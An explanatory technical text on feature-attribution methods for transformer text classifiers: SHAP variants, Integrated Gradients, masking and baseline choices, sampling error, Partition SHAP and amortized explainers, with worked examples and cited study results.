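SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree only loosely on real text. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) applied both to a transformer that classifies clinical studies by whether they are methodologically rigorous. They used Partition SHAP, a faster variant that masks groups of tokens together. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.367 across 80,901 tokens from 200 texts.

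Neither SHAP nor Integrated Gradients was clearly better. When the researchers masked tokens in order of their scores and measured how the prediction changed, SHAP scored 0.222 and Integrated Gradients 0.225, where higher is better. SHAP was better at finding words that counted against rigour, and Integrated Gradients at finding words that counted in favour. This difference may be partly due to the padding text that Integrated Gradients used as its baseline, which the classifier already leaned towards calling "not rigorous", with only an 11.7% probability of being rigorous. Integrated Gradients was also faster, taking 30 steps, while Partition SHAP needed 86 masked versions of a 512-token text.

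Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, found a similarly weak match between Partition SHAP and Integrated Gradients in a model that detects dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. The model is given a transcript followed by a sentence about the patient's diagnosis with one word blanked out, and its prediction for the blank gives the diagnosis. Both methods highlighted words about the picture, such as "reach" and "cookie", and fillers such as "well". But their scores for individual words had a rank correlation of only 0.362, and the scores had the same sign for 11 of 20 words.

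These figures are weaker evidence than those of Zhou and colleagues. The 20 words had the most extreme average scores under Integrated Gradients, and the SHAP scores came from a single training run of the model. With 20 pairs, unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least this far from zero more than one time in ten. Still, the study shows that it would be risky to tell a doctor that a particular word pointed to dementia, since a second reasonable method might give that word the opposite sign.

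The available comparisons test relevance propagation against Integrated Gradients, not SHAP. You et al. tested two versions of relevance propagation on BERT, a widely used transformer, with sentences from film reviews. The relevance scores correlated at 0.22 and 0.52 with leave-one-out scores, compared with −0.05 for Integrated Gradients. Leave-one-out is a questionable standard, as the background section explains, but relevance propagation also did much better than Integrated Gradients in a masking test. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) likewise found relevance propagation more faithful, though on models of cell data rather than text. These results don't establish that relevance propagation beats SHAP. Integrated Gradients did about as well as SHAP on one medical classifier and poorly on BERT, so its performance evidently depends on the model, the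 baseline and the test.

Attention weights can be useful when combined with gradients. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the value function. In the most successful version, the value of a coalition is

$$v(S)=\sum_{i\in S}m_i$$

where mᵢ is based on the attention that token i receives from the special token whose vector the classifier reads. The method multiplies each such weight by its gradient, counts negative gradients as zero, and averages over the whole network. Because v is a plain sum, a token adds the same amount to every coalition, so its Shapley value is simply mᵢ. There is nothing left to sample, and one forward and one backward pass are enough.

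The researchers tested this on BERT by masking the highest-ranked tokens and measuring the average drop in the model's output. A larger drop is better:

| Method | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention only | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Attention with gradients | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

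Attention alone did better than chance but much worse than SHAP. Attention combined with gradients roughly matched SHAP on sentences, beat it on full reviews and fell behind on news. In a second test, which kept only the top tokens, SHAP preserved the prediction better on both full reviews and news. Attention with gradients is therefore a serious alternative to SHAP for ranking words, and it takes less compute. However, its scores can't be negative, so they can't show that "bad" counts against a positive review. The scores also add up to a total based on attention, not to the change in the model's output.

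### Choosing a method

SHAP is the natural choice when only the model's inputs and outputs are available, or when the comparison includes models that have no gradients or attention weights. It also suits questions about removing words, such as how much of a probability depends on the word "illegal", because the user decides what counts as removal. SHAP runs the model many times, so the texts should be few or short enough to keep this practical.

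If the model's weights are available, a gradient method fits better than SHAP for explaining thousands of texts or for producing an explanation while a user waits. Integrated Gradients is the simplest option if the signs of the scores matter. Its baseline needs checking first, because if the model already makes a strong prediction for the baseline text, the scores describe a change from that prediction rather than from a neutral one. Running SHAP on a sample of the texts will show how much the conclusions depend on the method.

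Some questions require looking inside the network, however much compute is available. To find out where a model stores a piece of information, researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on its internal vectors. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde did this with the dementia model. From the vector at the blanked-out word, the probe recovered the diagnosis with a score of 0.80 out of 1, compared with 0.47 when they shuffled the labels. Integrated Gradients had marked certain words as evidence of dementia, but putting them back into a masked transcript lowered the predicted probability of dementia instead of raising it. The probe located information that the word scores had not traced to particular words. It did not show whether the model uses that information. Testing that would require changing the internal vectors and measuring the effect on the output.

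## Choosing the output, the text units and the way words are removed

Using SHAP requires choosing which output of the model to explain, what counts as one part of the text, and what the model receives in place of an absent part. Together, these choices determine the players and the value function, and therefore the scores. The software has defaults for all three, so people often make these choices without noticing.

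### Probability or log-odds

The scores for "not bad film" have so far been in log-odds. If the classifier's outputs are probabilities instead, the Shapley values are 0.245 for "not", −0.014 for "bad" and 0 for "film". They still add up to the change in output, from 0.50 to 0.73, but the score of "bad" is now about an eighteenth the size of the score of "not", compared with a fifth in log-odds.

Log-odds and probability scores differ more when the model is nearly certain, because a probability cannot rise above 1. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, gives the example of two cues that support the same prediction. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. If removing the other as well brings the log-odds down to 1.1, a probability of 0.750, each cue has a Shapley value of 1.7 in log-odds.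 In probability, a cue adds 0.192 if it is added first and 0.046 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.119. In a text where the same cues raised the log-odds from −1.7 to 1.7, each would have a value of 0.346 in probability, almost three times as much for the same evidence.

SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, a tutorial for the shap library, explains the same film reviews in both probability and log-odds. One excerpt complains of cheap cardboard sets and stilted dialogue, but DistilBERT gives it a 92% probability of being positive. In probability, the second of its two uses of "good" scores 0.268, while the four words "it is to good", which contain the first, score 0.102 together. In log-odds, both score about 1.4. Only the probability scores would lead a reader to conclude that one word was mainly responsible.

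The tutorial recommends log-odds. An additive surrogate has a better chance of fitting log-odds than probabilities, because the classifier's last layer computes logits as sums, which softmax then transforms nonlinearly. The tutorial gives two weaker reasons, that probabilities are not additive and that the conversion makes the scores sum correctly to the output. The second is mistaken, because local accuracy ensures that the scores sum correctly on either scale. Even with log-odds, the surrogate may fit badly. On one task, Delaunay found that it typically reproduced 3% of the variation in the probabilities and 33% of the variation in the log-odds, although these figures are not directly comparable because they describe different targets.

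Log-odds distort the other end of the scale. A fall from 0.01 to 0.0001 counts as much as a fall from 0.5 to 0.01, about 4.6 in both cases, so masked texts that already have a very low probability can dominate the scores. At a probability of exactly 0 or 1, the log-odds are infinite, and the software has to clip them. Delaunay clipped probabilities at 0.0001 and 0.9999. Varying the limit between 0.00001 and 0.001 did not change the ranking of the words.

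Delaunay's audit, from November 2026, compared the two scales on six decision models, which are language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without generating text. The 100 inputs were 60 pairs of sentences, where the question was whether one follows from the other, and 40 invented notes about emergency patients. The comparison used 512 coalitions for each input. Each scale scored slightly better on the test stated in its own units, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

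Single explanations can still change. One note described a man with "sudden facial droop and slurred speech", and the model gave a probability of 0.987 that he needed immediate care. These were the five highest-scoring words:

| Rank | Kernel SHAP, probability | Kernel SHAP, log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | slurred, 0.154 | droop, 1.091 |
| 2 | ambulance, 0.146 | slurred, 1.071 |
| 3 | sudden, 0.128 | sudden, 1.013 |
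| 4 | emergency, 0.124 | ambulance, 0.888 |
| 5 | droop, 0.105 | emergency, 0.834 |

In log-odds, the three words that describe the stroke come first. In probability, "ambulance" outranks two of them.

In Delaunay's tests on pairs of words, the more accurate scale depended on the rule given to the model. The test notes contained code words, and the rule told the model to answer "immediate" if it found them. When either of two code words was enough, log-odds correctly showed the pair as redundant in 97.5% of cases and probability in 87.7%. When the rule required both words, probability gave the correct result for every pair and log-odds for only 91.1%, because clipping near zero added noise.

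Log-odds suit confident predictions with several overlapping reasons. Probabilities are easier to explain to a lay reader and safer when many masked texts have a probability near zero. Both sets of scores can come from the same model runs, so computing both to see whether the top words change takes almost no extra computation.

### Which class to explain

With two classes, switching from "positive" to "negative" only reverses the signs. With more classes, a word can matter in different ways for each. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, asked a transformer to assign companies to industries. One description was "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace", and they explained the effect of "AI" and "lending" with these four outputs:

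| Words left in place | Probability of technology | Probability of finance |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| AI | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| lending | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| AI, lending | 0.56 | 0.33 |

For technology, "AI" scores 0.55 and "lending" −0.22. For finance, "AI" scores −0.31 and "lending" 0.48. To explain why the model gave technology a higher probability than finance, one can subtract the finance scores from the technology scores, which gives 0.86 for "AI" and −0.70 for "lending". Because of additivity, this is the same as explaining the difference between the two probabilities.

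For log-odds with several classes, Delaunay compares the predicted class with all the others combined, so no reference class is needed. The raw logit of a class differs from its log-odds because it can change when the probabilities do not. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a word that raised every logit by 1 would get a score of 1 without changing any probability.

Some methods explain the whole distribution over classes rather than a single class. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains language models that classify table rows written out as text, measures how closely the new distribution resembles the original one. Its scores show how much each field matters, but not which class the field favours.

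### Tokens, words or longer passages

A transformer takes tokens as input, and a token may be only part of a word. Masking one token of a longer word leaves a fragment, and a score for "-dimensional" or "fi" is hard to interpret because most people think in words. A common solution, which Ghosh used for the news-bias detectors, is to add up the token scores within each word.

Summing the Shapley values of a word's tokens can give a different result from treating the word as one player. Suppose a classifier's output rises by 1 only if the tokens "over", "rated" and "sequel" are all present. Each token has a Shapley value of 1/3, so "overrated" gets 2/3 and "sequel" gets 1/3. If the players are whole words, each word gets 1/2. Summing can therefore give a word more credit simply because the tokenizer splits it into more pieces.

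The choice between words and tokens may make little difference in practice. When Delaunay switched from words to tokens for one small model, Kernel SHAP's results on a removal test changed by at most 0.02 on a scale that goes up to 1. One advantage of using words is that scores for models with different vocabularies refer to the same units.

Longer units reduce the number of coalitions and suit long documents. Chen and Guo applied SHAP to the risk section of Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 annual report, which is about 20 pages long. They treated the text under each of its six headings as one unit, which gave 64 coalitions in total. ChatGPT 5.2 rated the risk in each coalition's text from 0 to 10, and the full section averaged 10. Credit risks contributed 4.04 points to this score, market and liquidity risks 2.75, and general risk factors only 0.22.

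Chen and Guo consider the rating consistent with the bank's collapse in March 2023. But Wells Fargo's 2024 report also got a 10, so the rating does not distinguish a failing bank from a surviving one. The scores also saturate, because the scale stops at 10. Once a few headings have raised the rating close to 10, another heading can add very little, however serious its contents.

### TransSHAP and its successors

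The units were once a practical obstacle. The original Kernel SHAP software expected a table of numbers and a function that returned probabilities, while BERT takes text and splits it into tokens of its own. Kokalj, Škrlj and colleagues (2021), in *BERT meets Shapley*, connected the two with a method called TransSHAP:

1. Split the text into words, emojis and selected punctuation marks.
2. Give each distinct fragment a number, so that the text becomes a row of numbers.
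3. Let Kernel SHAP alter the row.
4. Turn each altered row back into words and pass them to BERT's tokenizer, which splits them into tokens.
5. Run BERT and return its probabilities to Kernel SHAP, which calculates a score for each word.

The perturbation happens before BERT's tokenizer splits the text, so each score belongs to a whole word. Kokalj and colleagues demonstrated this on a BERT model they had trained on 87,428 English tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral. Its accuracy was 66.6%.

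TransSHAP also has a new display, a bar chart that keeps the words in their original order. In a survey, 38 people, mostly researchers and PhD students with some experience of classifiers, saw one example in three displays. They were asked which display they liked, so the survey did not test whether the scores were right. LIME's display got 54.3% of the votes, TransSHAP's 40.0% and SHAP's 5.7%. These percentages match 19, 14 and 2 votes out of 35, so three participants apparently did not vote.

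The current shap library no longer requires the conversion to numbers. The user passes in the classifier and the text, and a component called a masker splits the text with the model's own tokenizer and hides parts of it. The units are again tokens, although Partition SHAP may give several neighbouring tokens one joint score. The library now also shows the scores in reading order.

### What takes the place of an absent word

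The reference page for SHAP's text masker lists four settings. One selects the tokenizer, and another determines whether the model receives text or token IDs. The other two matter more for the scores. One sets the symbol that replaces a hidden token, which by default is the tokenizer's own mask symbol or, if it has none, three dots. The other determines whether consecutive hidden tokens share one symbol or each get their own.

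SHAP's sentiment tutorial shows how much these two settings can matter, using the sentence "I like this movie." with the words "like" and "this" hidden:

| Text given to the model | Log-odds of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Full sentence | 5.16 |
| A mask symbol for each hidden word | 0.60 |
| Three dots for both hidden words | 4.22 |

Hiding the same two words lowers the output by 4.56 in one case and 0.94 in the other. The example changes both settings at once, so it does not show which one causes the difference.

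The settings also affect the base value. In the tutorial, this value is the log-odds for the fully masked text, which is −0.25 for one review and −0.16 for another. The base value therefore doesn't depend on the model alone, and it needs checking for the same reason as the baseline of Integrated Gradients.

There are several alternatives to a mask symbol:

- *Deletion* closes the gap, so the remaining words move together. TabSHAP deletes a field's name and value as a unit and puts nothing in their place.
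- *Padding* uses the symbol that normally fills up short texts. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of models that read both text and images, includes this option in a comparison of six removal methods.
- *An average vector* replaces the token's own vector with the mean over a dataset, another option in that comparison.
- *Attention masking* leaves the token in place but stops the rest of the network from reading it.
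- *Replacement words* can come from a random draw, a language model or a person. TransSHAP drew them at random, which its developers admitted could produce unintelligible sentences.

Removing words with padding, average vectors or attention masking requires access to the model's token IDs, embeddings or attention mask, so these methods cannot be used with a classifier that accepts only strings.

### Why masked text can distort the scores

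The model was trained on ordinary sentences, and most coalitions do not look like them. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad", which becomes "movie bad" after deletion. Replacing words with mask symbols also produces unfamiliar input. BERT's pretraining included mask symbols, but only in place of a minority of the words. Many newer language models were trained to predict the next token, without mask symbols.

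Mask symbols can distort the scores. Suppose each one lowers the log-odds by 0.3, whichever word it replaces. For "not bad film", the base value falls from 0 to −0.9, and every word's score rises by 0.3, because adding the word also removes a mask symbol. "Not" now scores 1.55, "bad" 0.05 and "film" 0.30. These scores still sum to the difference between the output and the base value, but "film" gets a positive score although the classifier ignores it, and the score for "bad" changes from negative to positive.

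Delaunay's results contain evidence of such an effect in one small decision model. The audit hid words in random order, up to half of the text, and recorded the average drop in the probability of the predicted answer:

| Task | Words deleted | Words replaced with a mask placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, three options | 0.195 | 0.297 |
| Sentence pairs, yes or no | 0.156 | 0.234 |
| Emergency notes, three options | 0.056 | 0.111 |
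| Emergency notes, yes or no | 0.052 | 0.086 |

The same words were missing in both columns, so the larger drops on the right must come from the placeholders themselves or from leaving open the gaps that deletion closes. The placeholder was absent from the first stage of training for this model's backbone, which is why Delaunay used deletion by default.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a more systematic version of the problem. Their clearest example is a classifier for brain scans that correctly detects a tumour, but switches to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant parts of the image and leave the tumour visible. To measure this missingness bias, they compare how often the model predicts each class on complete and on masked inputs:

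$$\text{bias}=\sum_c q_c\ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here p is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q is the same share for masked inputs. If a sentiment classifier labels half of the complete reviews positive but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.37. If the shares are equal, the bias is 0. The measure cannot distinguish distortion from a reasonable response to missing information, since even a sound classifier must assign some class when the informative words are gone.

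Sridhar and colleagues also warn that people can exploit the problem. A developer could hide a model's use of race or gender from SHAP by making the model behave differently on masked inputs.

### Remedies

One remedy is to replace the removed words with natural language. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argued for altered texts that resemble those the model was trained on. Mihaila and colleagues applied this idea to LIME, but the same kind of replacement could also be used to compute the value function for SHAP. They kept the words in each coalition unchanged and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill in the rest. Of the 20 versions of each text, half were meant to preserve the predicted class and half to change it.

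In tests on BERT classifiers, using 150 texts in which people had marked the important words, the method matched the marked words better than LIME, Partition SHAP and Integrated Gradients did on all three datasets. On film-review sentences, it ranked a marked word above an unmarked one 68% of the time, compared with 67% for Integrated Gradients and 50% for chance. Agreement with people does not prove that an explanation is faithful to the model. The replacements are also not neutral. If the language model replaces "terrible" with "great" to change the class, the score measures the difference between two opposites, not the effect of leaving "terrible" out.

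A second remedy is to train the model on masked texts, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. This takes computing power and access to the weights. It also produces a different model, so the explanation is useful only if the retrained model is the one in use.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a cheaper correction called MCal, which leaves the model alone and adjusts its output. It takes the logits z for a masked input and computes

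$$z'=Wz+b$$

The matrix W and the vector b together contain only six numbers for two classes and 12 for three. MCal fits them so that the corrected prediction for a masked input is as close as possible to the model's prediction for the complete input. The bias depends on how much of the input is missing, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each level of masking, such as 10% or 20%.

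In tests on Llama-3.1-8B with two sets of medical exam questions, and on images and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did. This supports the idea that much of the distortion is a simple shift in the outputs, like the 0.3 per mask symbol in the example above. But the main test of whether SHAP's scores improved used brain scans, not text. MCal may also overcorrect, because its target is the original prediction even when the masking has removed the words that justified it.

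### Choosing a neutral baseline text

Chen and Guo replace absent words with neutral ones that they choose by hand. They use baseline Shapley values, a variant that Sundararajan and Najmi named, in which

$$v(S)=f(\bar x_S;\,x'_{N\setminus S})$$

The words in S come from the real text, and all others come from a fixed baseline text x′. In one example, the real text is a sentence about a company that reported strong earnings for the quarter, and the baseline is "The company reported financial statement for this year". FinBERT, a transformer for financial language, scores the baseline at −0.04 and the real sentence at 0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1. Of the 0.98 difference, "strong" accounts for 0.95, "earnings" for 0.05 and "for this quarter" for −0.02. When "stable" replaces "strong", the sentence scores 0.87, and "stable" accounts for 0.57 of the difference from the baseline and "earnings"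 for 0.34.

Chen and Guo argue for this method with axioms that express what a financial expert would expect. Two of them concern single words:

- If using the real word instead of its baseline never lowers the output, whatever the other words are, its score must not be negative.
- If "strong" gives at least as high an output as "stable" in every context, its score must be at least as high.

They prove that baseline Shapley values satisfy both, because an average of effects that are never negative can't be negative. Another axiom allows comparisons of the same word across two models or classes if its effect in one is at least as large as in the other in every context. They also show that no such guarantee exists for comparing different words across different models.

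The proofs are sound, but their conditions are demanding. The effect of "bad" in "not bad film" changes sign with its neighbours, so the axioms don't determine the sign of its score. The axioms also give no reason to prefer neutral sentences to mask symbols. The shap library's text masker produces one fixed replacement for each coalition and does no averaging, so when every hidden token gets its own symbol, the library also computes baseline Shapley values, with a row of symbols as the baseline. A neutral sentence keeps the mixed texts closer to normal language, but it requires writing a baseline for every text.

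Chen and Guo suggest two baselines for long documents. Comparing against an empty text shows how much each section contributes to the total risk rating, while comparing against the previous year's report shows what has changed. With the second baseline, a section copied word for word from the previous report gets a score of zero, however serious the risk it describes.

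## Estimating the scores with a limited number of model runs

Exact SHAP scores for a text of n parts require a model run for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions, or about a million runs for 20 words. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, timed a BERT classifier at 89 seconds for 8,000 masked versions of a sentence pair. At that speed, an exact explanation would take more than three hours for 20 words and about 139 days for 30.

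SHAP therefore usually uses a few hundred or a few thousand coalitions. The resulting scores are estimates, so they contain sampling error in addition to any distortion from the masking.

### Sampling error and how to detect it

Suppose Kernel SHAP can use only three of the six partly masked versions of "not bad film". The scores then depend on which three it draws:

| Coalitions in the sample | not | bad | film |
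|---|---|---|---|
| The three single words | 0.67 | −0.83 | 1.17 |
| The three pairs of words | 1.83 | 0.33 | −1.17 |
| All six (exact) | 1.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

"Film" never affects the classifier, yet it gets the highest score from one sample and the lowest from the other. Each row still adds up to 1, apart from rounding, so checking the sum can't reveal sampling error.

The software draws coalitions with a random-number generator, and a number called the seed determines which ones it draws. If repeating the calculation with a different seed changes the scores a lot, the sample is too small. Always using the same seed makes the scores reproducible but no more accurate.

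A second check is to compare estimates from 1,000 and 4,000 coalitions, which should differ by no more than the spread between seeds would suggest. Covert and Lee separated the error of Kernel SHAP into variance, the spread between repeated estimates, and bias, the error that remains after averaging many estimates. In their tests on tabular data, nearly all of the error was variance, so comparing seeds should catch most of it. The variance was inversely proportional to the number of coalitions, so halving the typical error takes four times as many model runs.

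### How much the scores changed on BERT

Yang and colleagues measured this instability on two BERT classifiers. One labelled Yelp reviews as positive or negative, and the other judged whether one sentence follows from another. They explained 500 randomly chosen texts with five seeds each and compared the token rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means two seeds gave the same ranking and 0 means the rankings were unrelated.

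| Coalitions per text | Reviews: rank correlation | Reviews: shared tokens in top five | Reviews: seconds per text | Sentence pairs: rank correlation | Sentence pairs: shared tokens in top five | Sentence pairs: seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.4 | 0.52 | 3.19 | 20.4 |
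| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.3 | 0.76 | 4.08 | 89.5 |

With 200 coalitions, a common number at the time, two explanations of the same review generated with different random seeds shared only about one of their top five tokens. A single explanation therefore reflected the seed more than the classifier. The ranking still varied with the seed at 8,000 coalitions.

The average squared difference between two sets of scores is a poor measure of stability. With 25 coalitions, it rounded to 0.00 on the reviews because the scores were close in absolute terms, although the rankings were almost unrelated. For a text of more than 25 tokens, 25 coalitions provide fewer equations than there are scores to estimate.

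Longer texts gave less stable rankings, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. A simple explanation is that a longer text has more scores to estimate from the same number of coalitions. With 200 coalitions, there are ten model outputs per score in a 20-token text but only one in a 200-token text. Yang and colleagues instead suggest that a longer text contains more phrases, so the sample is more likely to miss an important one. That can't be the whole reason, because Covert and Lee's calculations show that each token has a 50% chance of being in a coalition, regardless of text length.

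The older sampling method, which averages over random joining orders, did surprisingly well. With 25 orders per review, it took 184 seconds and had a rank correlation of 0.84 between seeds. Each order takes about one model run per token, so 25 orders of a 100-token text need roughly 2,500 runs. On the sentence pairs, the method was about as stable as Kernel SHAP with 8,000 coalitions. These results are evidence against the usual view that regression always needs fewer runs, at least for the basic version of Kernel SHAP that Yang and colleagues tested.

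### Better samples for the regression

Paired sampling is the simplest improvement. Whenever the software draws a coalition, it also runs the model on the complement, the text that contains only the other words. In the table for "not bad film", each single word is the complement of a pair, and the errors in the first two rows cancel exactly.

Two complementary pairs are enough in this example. If a model has no joint effects of three or more words, each coalition S and its complement satisfy

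$$\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i=\tfrac12\bigl[v(S)-v(\varnothing)+v(N)-v(N\setminus S)\bigr]$$

For "not" and its complement "bad film", this gives ½(−0.5 − 0 + 1 + 2) = 1.25, the exact Shapley value. "Bad" and its complement give −0.25, so "film" must score 0 to satisfy the constraint on the sum. In a transformer with joint effects of three or more words, the equation is only approximate, but pairing still removes the error from two-word effects.

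Covert and Lee tested paired sampling on four tabular datasets. Without it, Kernel SHAP needed 2.5 to 14 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy, and about nine times as many on average. Their proof that pairing helps covered only a variant of the algorithm, but *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that pairing also helps ordinary Kernel SHAP.

A second improvement changes which coalition sizes the software draws. With 20 words, Kernel SHAP spends about 30% of its draws on coalitions of one or 19 words and only 3% on coalitions of ten. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, call this choice heuristic. Their alternative, Leverage SHAP, uses leverage scores, which measure how much influence one data point can have on a regression. They prove that the leverage score of a coalition of size s is

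$$\ell(s)=\binom{n}{s}^{-1}$$

Leverage SHAP samples coalitions in proportion to their leverage scores. A coalition's leverage score is one divided by the number of coalitions of the same size, so every size gets an equal share of the draws. For 20 words, each of the 19 possible sizes gets about 5%. The regression then reweights the coalitions to correct for this sampling, so it still estimates Shapley values. Leverage SHAP also uses paired sampling and avoids drawing the same coalition twice.

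Musco and Witter prove that the estimated surrogate fits almost as well as the best one if the number of runs is roughly proportional to n log n. They mention that later work established guarantees for Kernel SHAP too. Their bound on the error of the scores is looser when even the best surrogate fits the model badly, and in their experiments all the regression methods became less accurate in that case. In transformers, strong interactions between words make the surrogate fit badly, so they also make its scores harder to estimate.

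On eight tabular datasets, Leverage SHAP had on average about half the error of the shap library's Kernel SHAP. On Communities, the hardest dataset, with ten model runs per feature, the median squared error relative to the squared size of the scores was 0.088 for basic Kernel SHAP, 0.016 for the library's version and 0.009 for Leverage SHAP.

The library's version already uses pairing and avoids some repeated draws, which explains most of its advantage over the basic one. It may therefore be more stable on BERT than Yang and colleagues' figures suggest. But Musco and Witter tested tree-based models on tabular data, where they could calculate the exact scores for comparison, so the size of the gain on text is uncertain.

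### Partition SHAP: fewer coalitions by grouping the words

For text pipelines built with the transformers library, shap uses Partition SHAP, which doesn't sample from all the coalitions. It arranges the tokens in a tree of groups and only tests coalitions that fit the tree. The text masker supplies a tree meant to follow the structure of the sentence, though users can provide their own. SHAP's *_partition.py*, an older version of the source code, shows the procedure:

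1. Run the model on the full text and on the fully masked text.
2. Divide the text into its two largest groups, L and R, and run the model once with only L present and once with only R.
3. Measure the effect of L twice, as v(L) − v(∅) with R absent and as v(N) − v(R) with R present. The average is the score for L as a whole. Do the same for R.
4. Divide L into its own two groups and measure their effects, once with R absent and once with R present. Divide R in the same way.
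5. Continue until each group is a single token.

The results are Owen values. A word's Owen value is the average amount it adds over the joining orders that keep every group together, whereas its Shapley value is the average over all orders.

Each level of the tree has twice as many groups as the level above it, and the software has to test each group in twice as many contexts. For a balanced tree whose number of tokens is a power of two, the total number of runs is

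$$\frac{2(n^2+2)}{3}$$

That makes 172 runs for 16 tokens, 684 for 32 and 174,764 for 512. SHAP's documentation describes this growth as quadratic, compared with exponential growth for exact Shapley values. The reduction depends on the shape of the tree, and if each split removes only one token, the total is 2ⁿ again.

Partition SHAP saves model runs by skipping some coalitions. With four tokens in two pairs, it tests 12 of the 16 coalitions and skips the four that combine one token from each pair. It therefore doesn't directly measure how two single tokens from different groups jointly affect the output.

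#### The evaluation budget

The max_evals setting limits the number of runs, and its default in this version of the code is 500. A balanced tree of 16 tokens fits within that limit, but one of 32 does not. The software splits the groups with the largest effects first. When it reaches the limit, it divides the remaining effect of each unsplit group equally among its tokens.

This order works well if a few words matter and the rest don't. It can fail if the words in a group have opposite effects. Suppose a group contains "brilliant", which adds 2 to the log-odds, and "tedious", which subtracts 2. The group's total effect is zero, so it goes to the back of the queue. If the budget runs out before the group is reached, both words get a score of zero.

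With very few model runs, Partition SHAP leaves most tokens in unsplit groups. In the medical study by Zhou and colleagues, it ran the model on 86 masked versions of a 512-token text. Each split takes at least two runs, so 86 runs can separate at most 44 groups, and many tokens must have shared a score with their neighbours. That may be one reason the scores matched those of Integrated Gradients so poorly.

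#### The fixed-context setting

The fixed_context setting reduces the number of runs further by testing each group in one context instead of the default two. The software measures a group's effect with its neighbouring group in the tree absent if the value is 0, or present if it is 1. It then divides the two groups' joint effect equally among all their tokens. This takes only 2n runs for the whole tree, or 1,024 for 512 tokens.

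#### The tree changes the answer

Suppose a classifier reads the text "refund demanded urgently" and outputs 1 if "refund" and at least one of the other two words are present, and 0 otherwise. One tree groups "refund" with "demanded", and another groups "demanded" with "urgently".

| Method | refund | demanded | urgently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Owen value, "refund demanded" grouped | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
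| Owen value, "demanded urgently" grouped | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The classifier treats "demanded" and "urgently" the same way, but the first tree gives "urgently" a score of zero. That tree groups "refund" with "demanded", so "urgently" has to join either before both or after both. If it joins first, it doesn't change the output because "refund" is still missing. If it joins last, the output is already 1. It would make a difference only if it joined after "refund" and before "demanded".

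The fixed-context setting also changes the scores. With the first tree, setting it to 0 gives the three words scores of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and setting it to 1 gives them 1, 0 and 0. The scores add up to 1 in both cases.

SHAP's documentation presents the grouping as an advantage when features are closely related, because a group gets the same credit as it would as a single player. This is a good argument for keeping "New" and "York" together, but a weaker one for larger groups, whose boundaries come from an automatic rule rather than knowledge of the classifier. For a model that simply adds up separate effects, the tree makes no difference, because the Owen and Shapley values are the same. For a transformer, a word with a score of zero may still have affected the output.

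### Training a model to predict the scores

If there are many texts to explain, one can do most of the computation in advance by training a second model to predict the scores, which researchers call amortization. Yang and colleagues trained a BERT-based explainer to return a score for each token in a text. Its training targets were scores from the older sampling method with 25 joining orders, which had been the most stable option for reviews.

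The explainer took less than 0.05 seconds per text, about 60 times faster on reviews than Kernel SHAP with 200 coalitions. The table shows how well each method's ranking matched the reference scores:

| Method | Reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 200 coalitions | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 coalitions | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Kernel SHAP, 8,000 coalitions | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Trained explainer | 0.61 | 0.42 |

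On reviews, the explainer was faster and more accurate than Kernel SHAP with 2,000 coalitions. It did worse on sentence pairs, for which the researchers had fewer training examples. The reference scores were estimates, so even a perfect explainer could not have reached a correlation of 1.

The speed comparison leaves out the time needed to train the explainer. About 5,000 training reviews were enough for good results, but computing their reference scores takes around 255 hours at 184 seconds per review. The explainer saves time over Kernel SHAP with 2,000 coalitions only after about 27,500 reviews. It may also work on related texts. An explainer trained on Yelp reviews reached a correlation of 0.50 on film-review sentences, compared with 0.46 for Kernel SHAP with 100 coalitions.

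A trained explainer always returns the same scores for the same text, so changing the seed after training has no effect. The scores can differ between training runs, however. When Yang and colleagues trained explainers on different random tenths of the data, the explainers' rankings had a correlation of only 0.40 on reviews and 0.45 on sentence pairs. Retraining on all the data gave correlations of 0.76 and 0.77.

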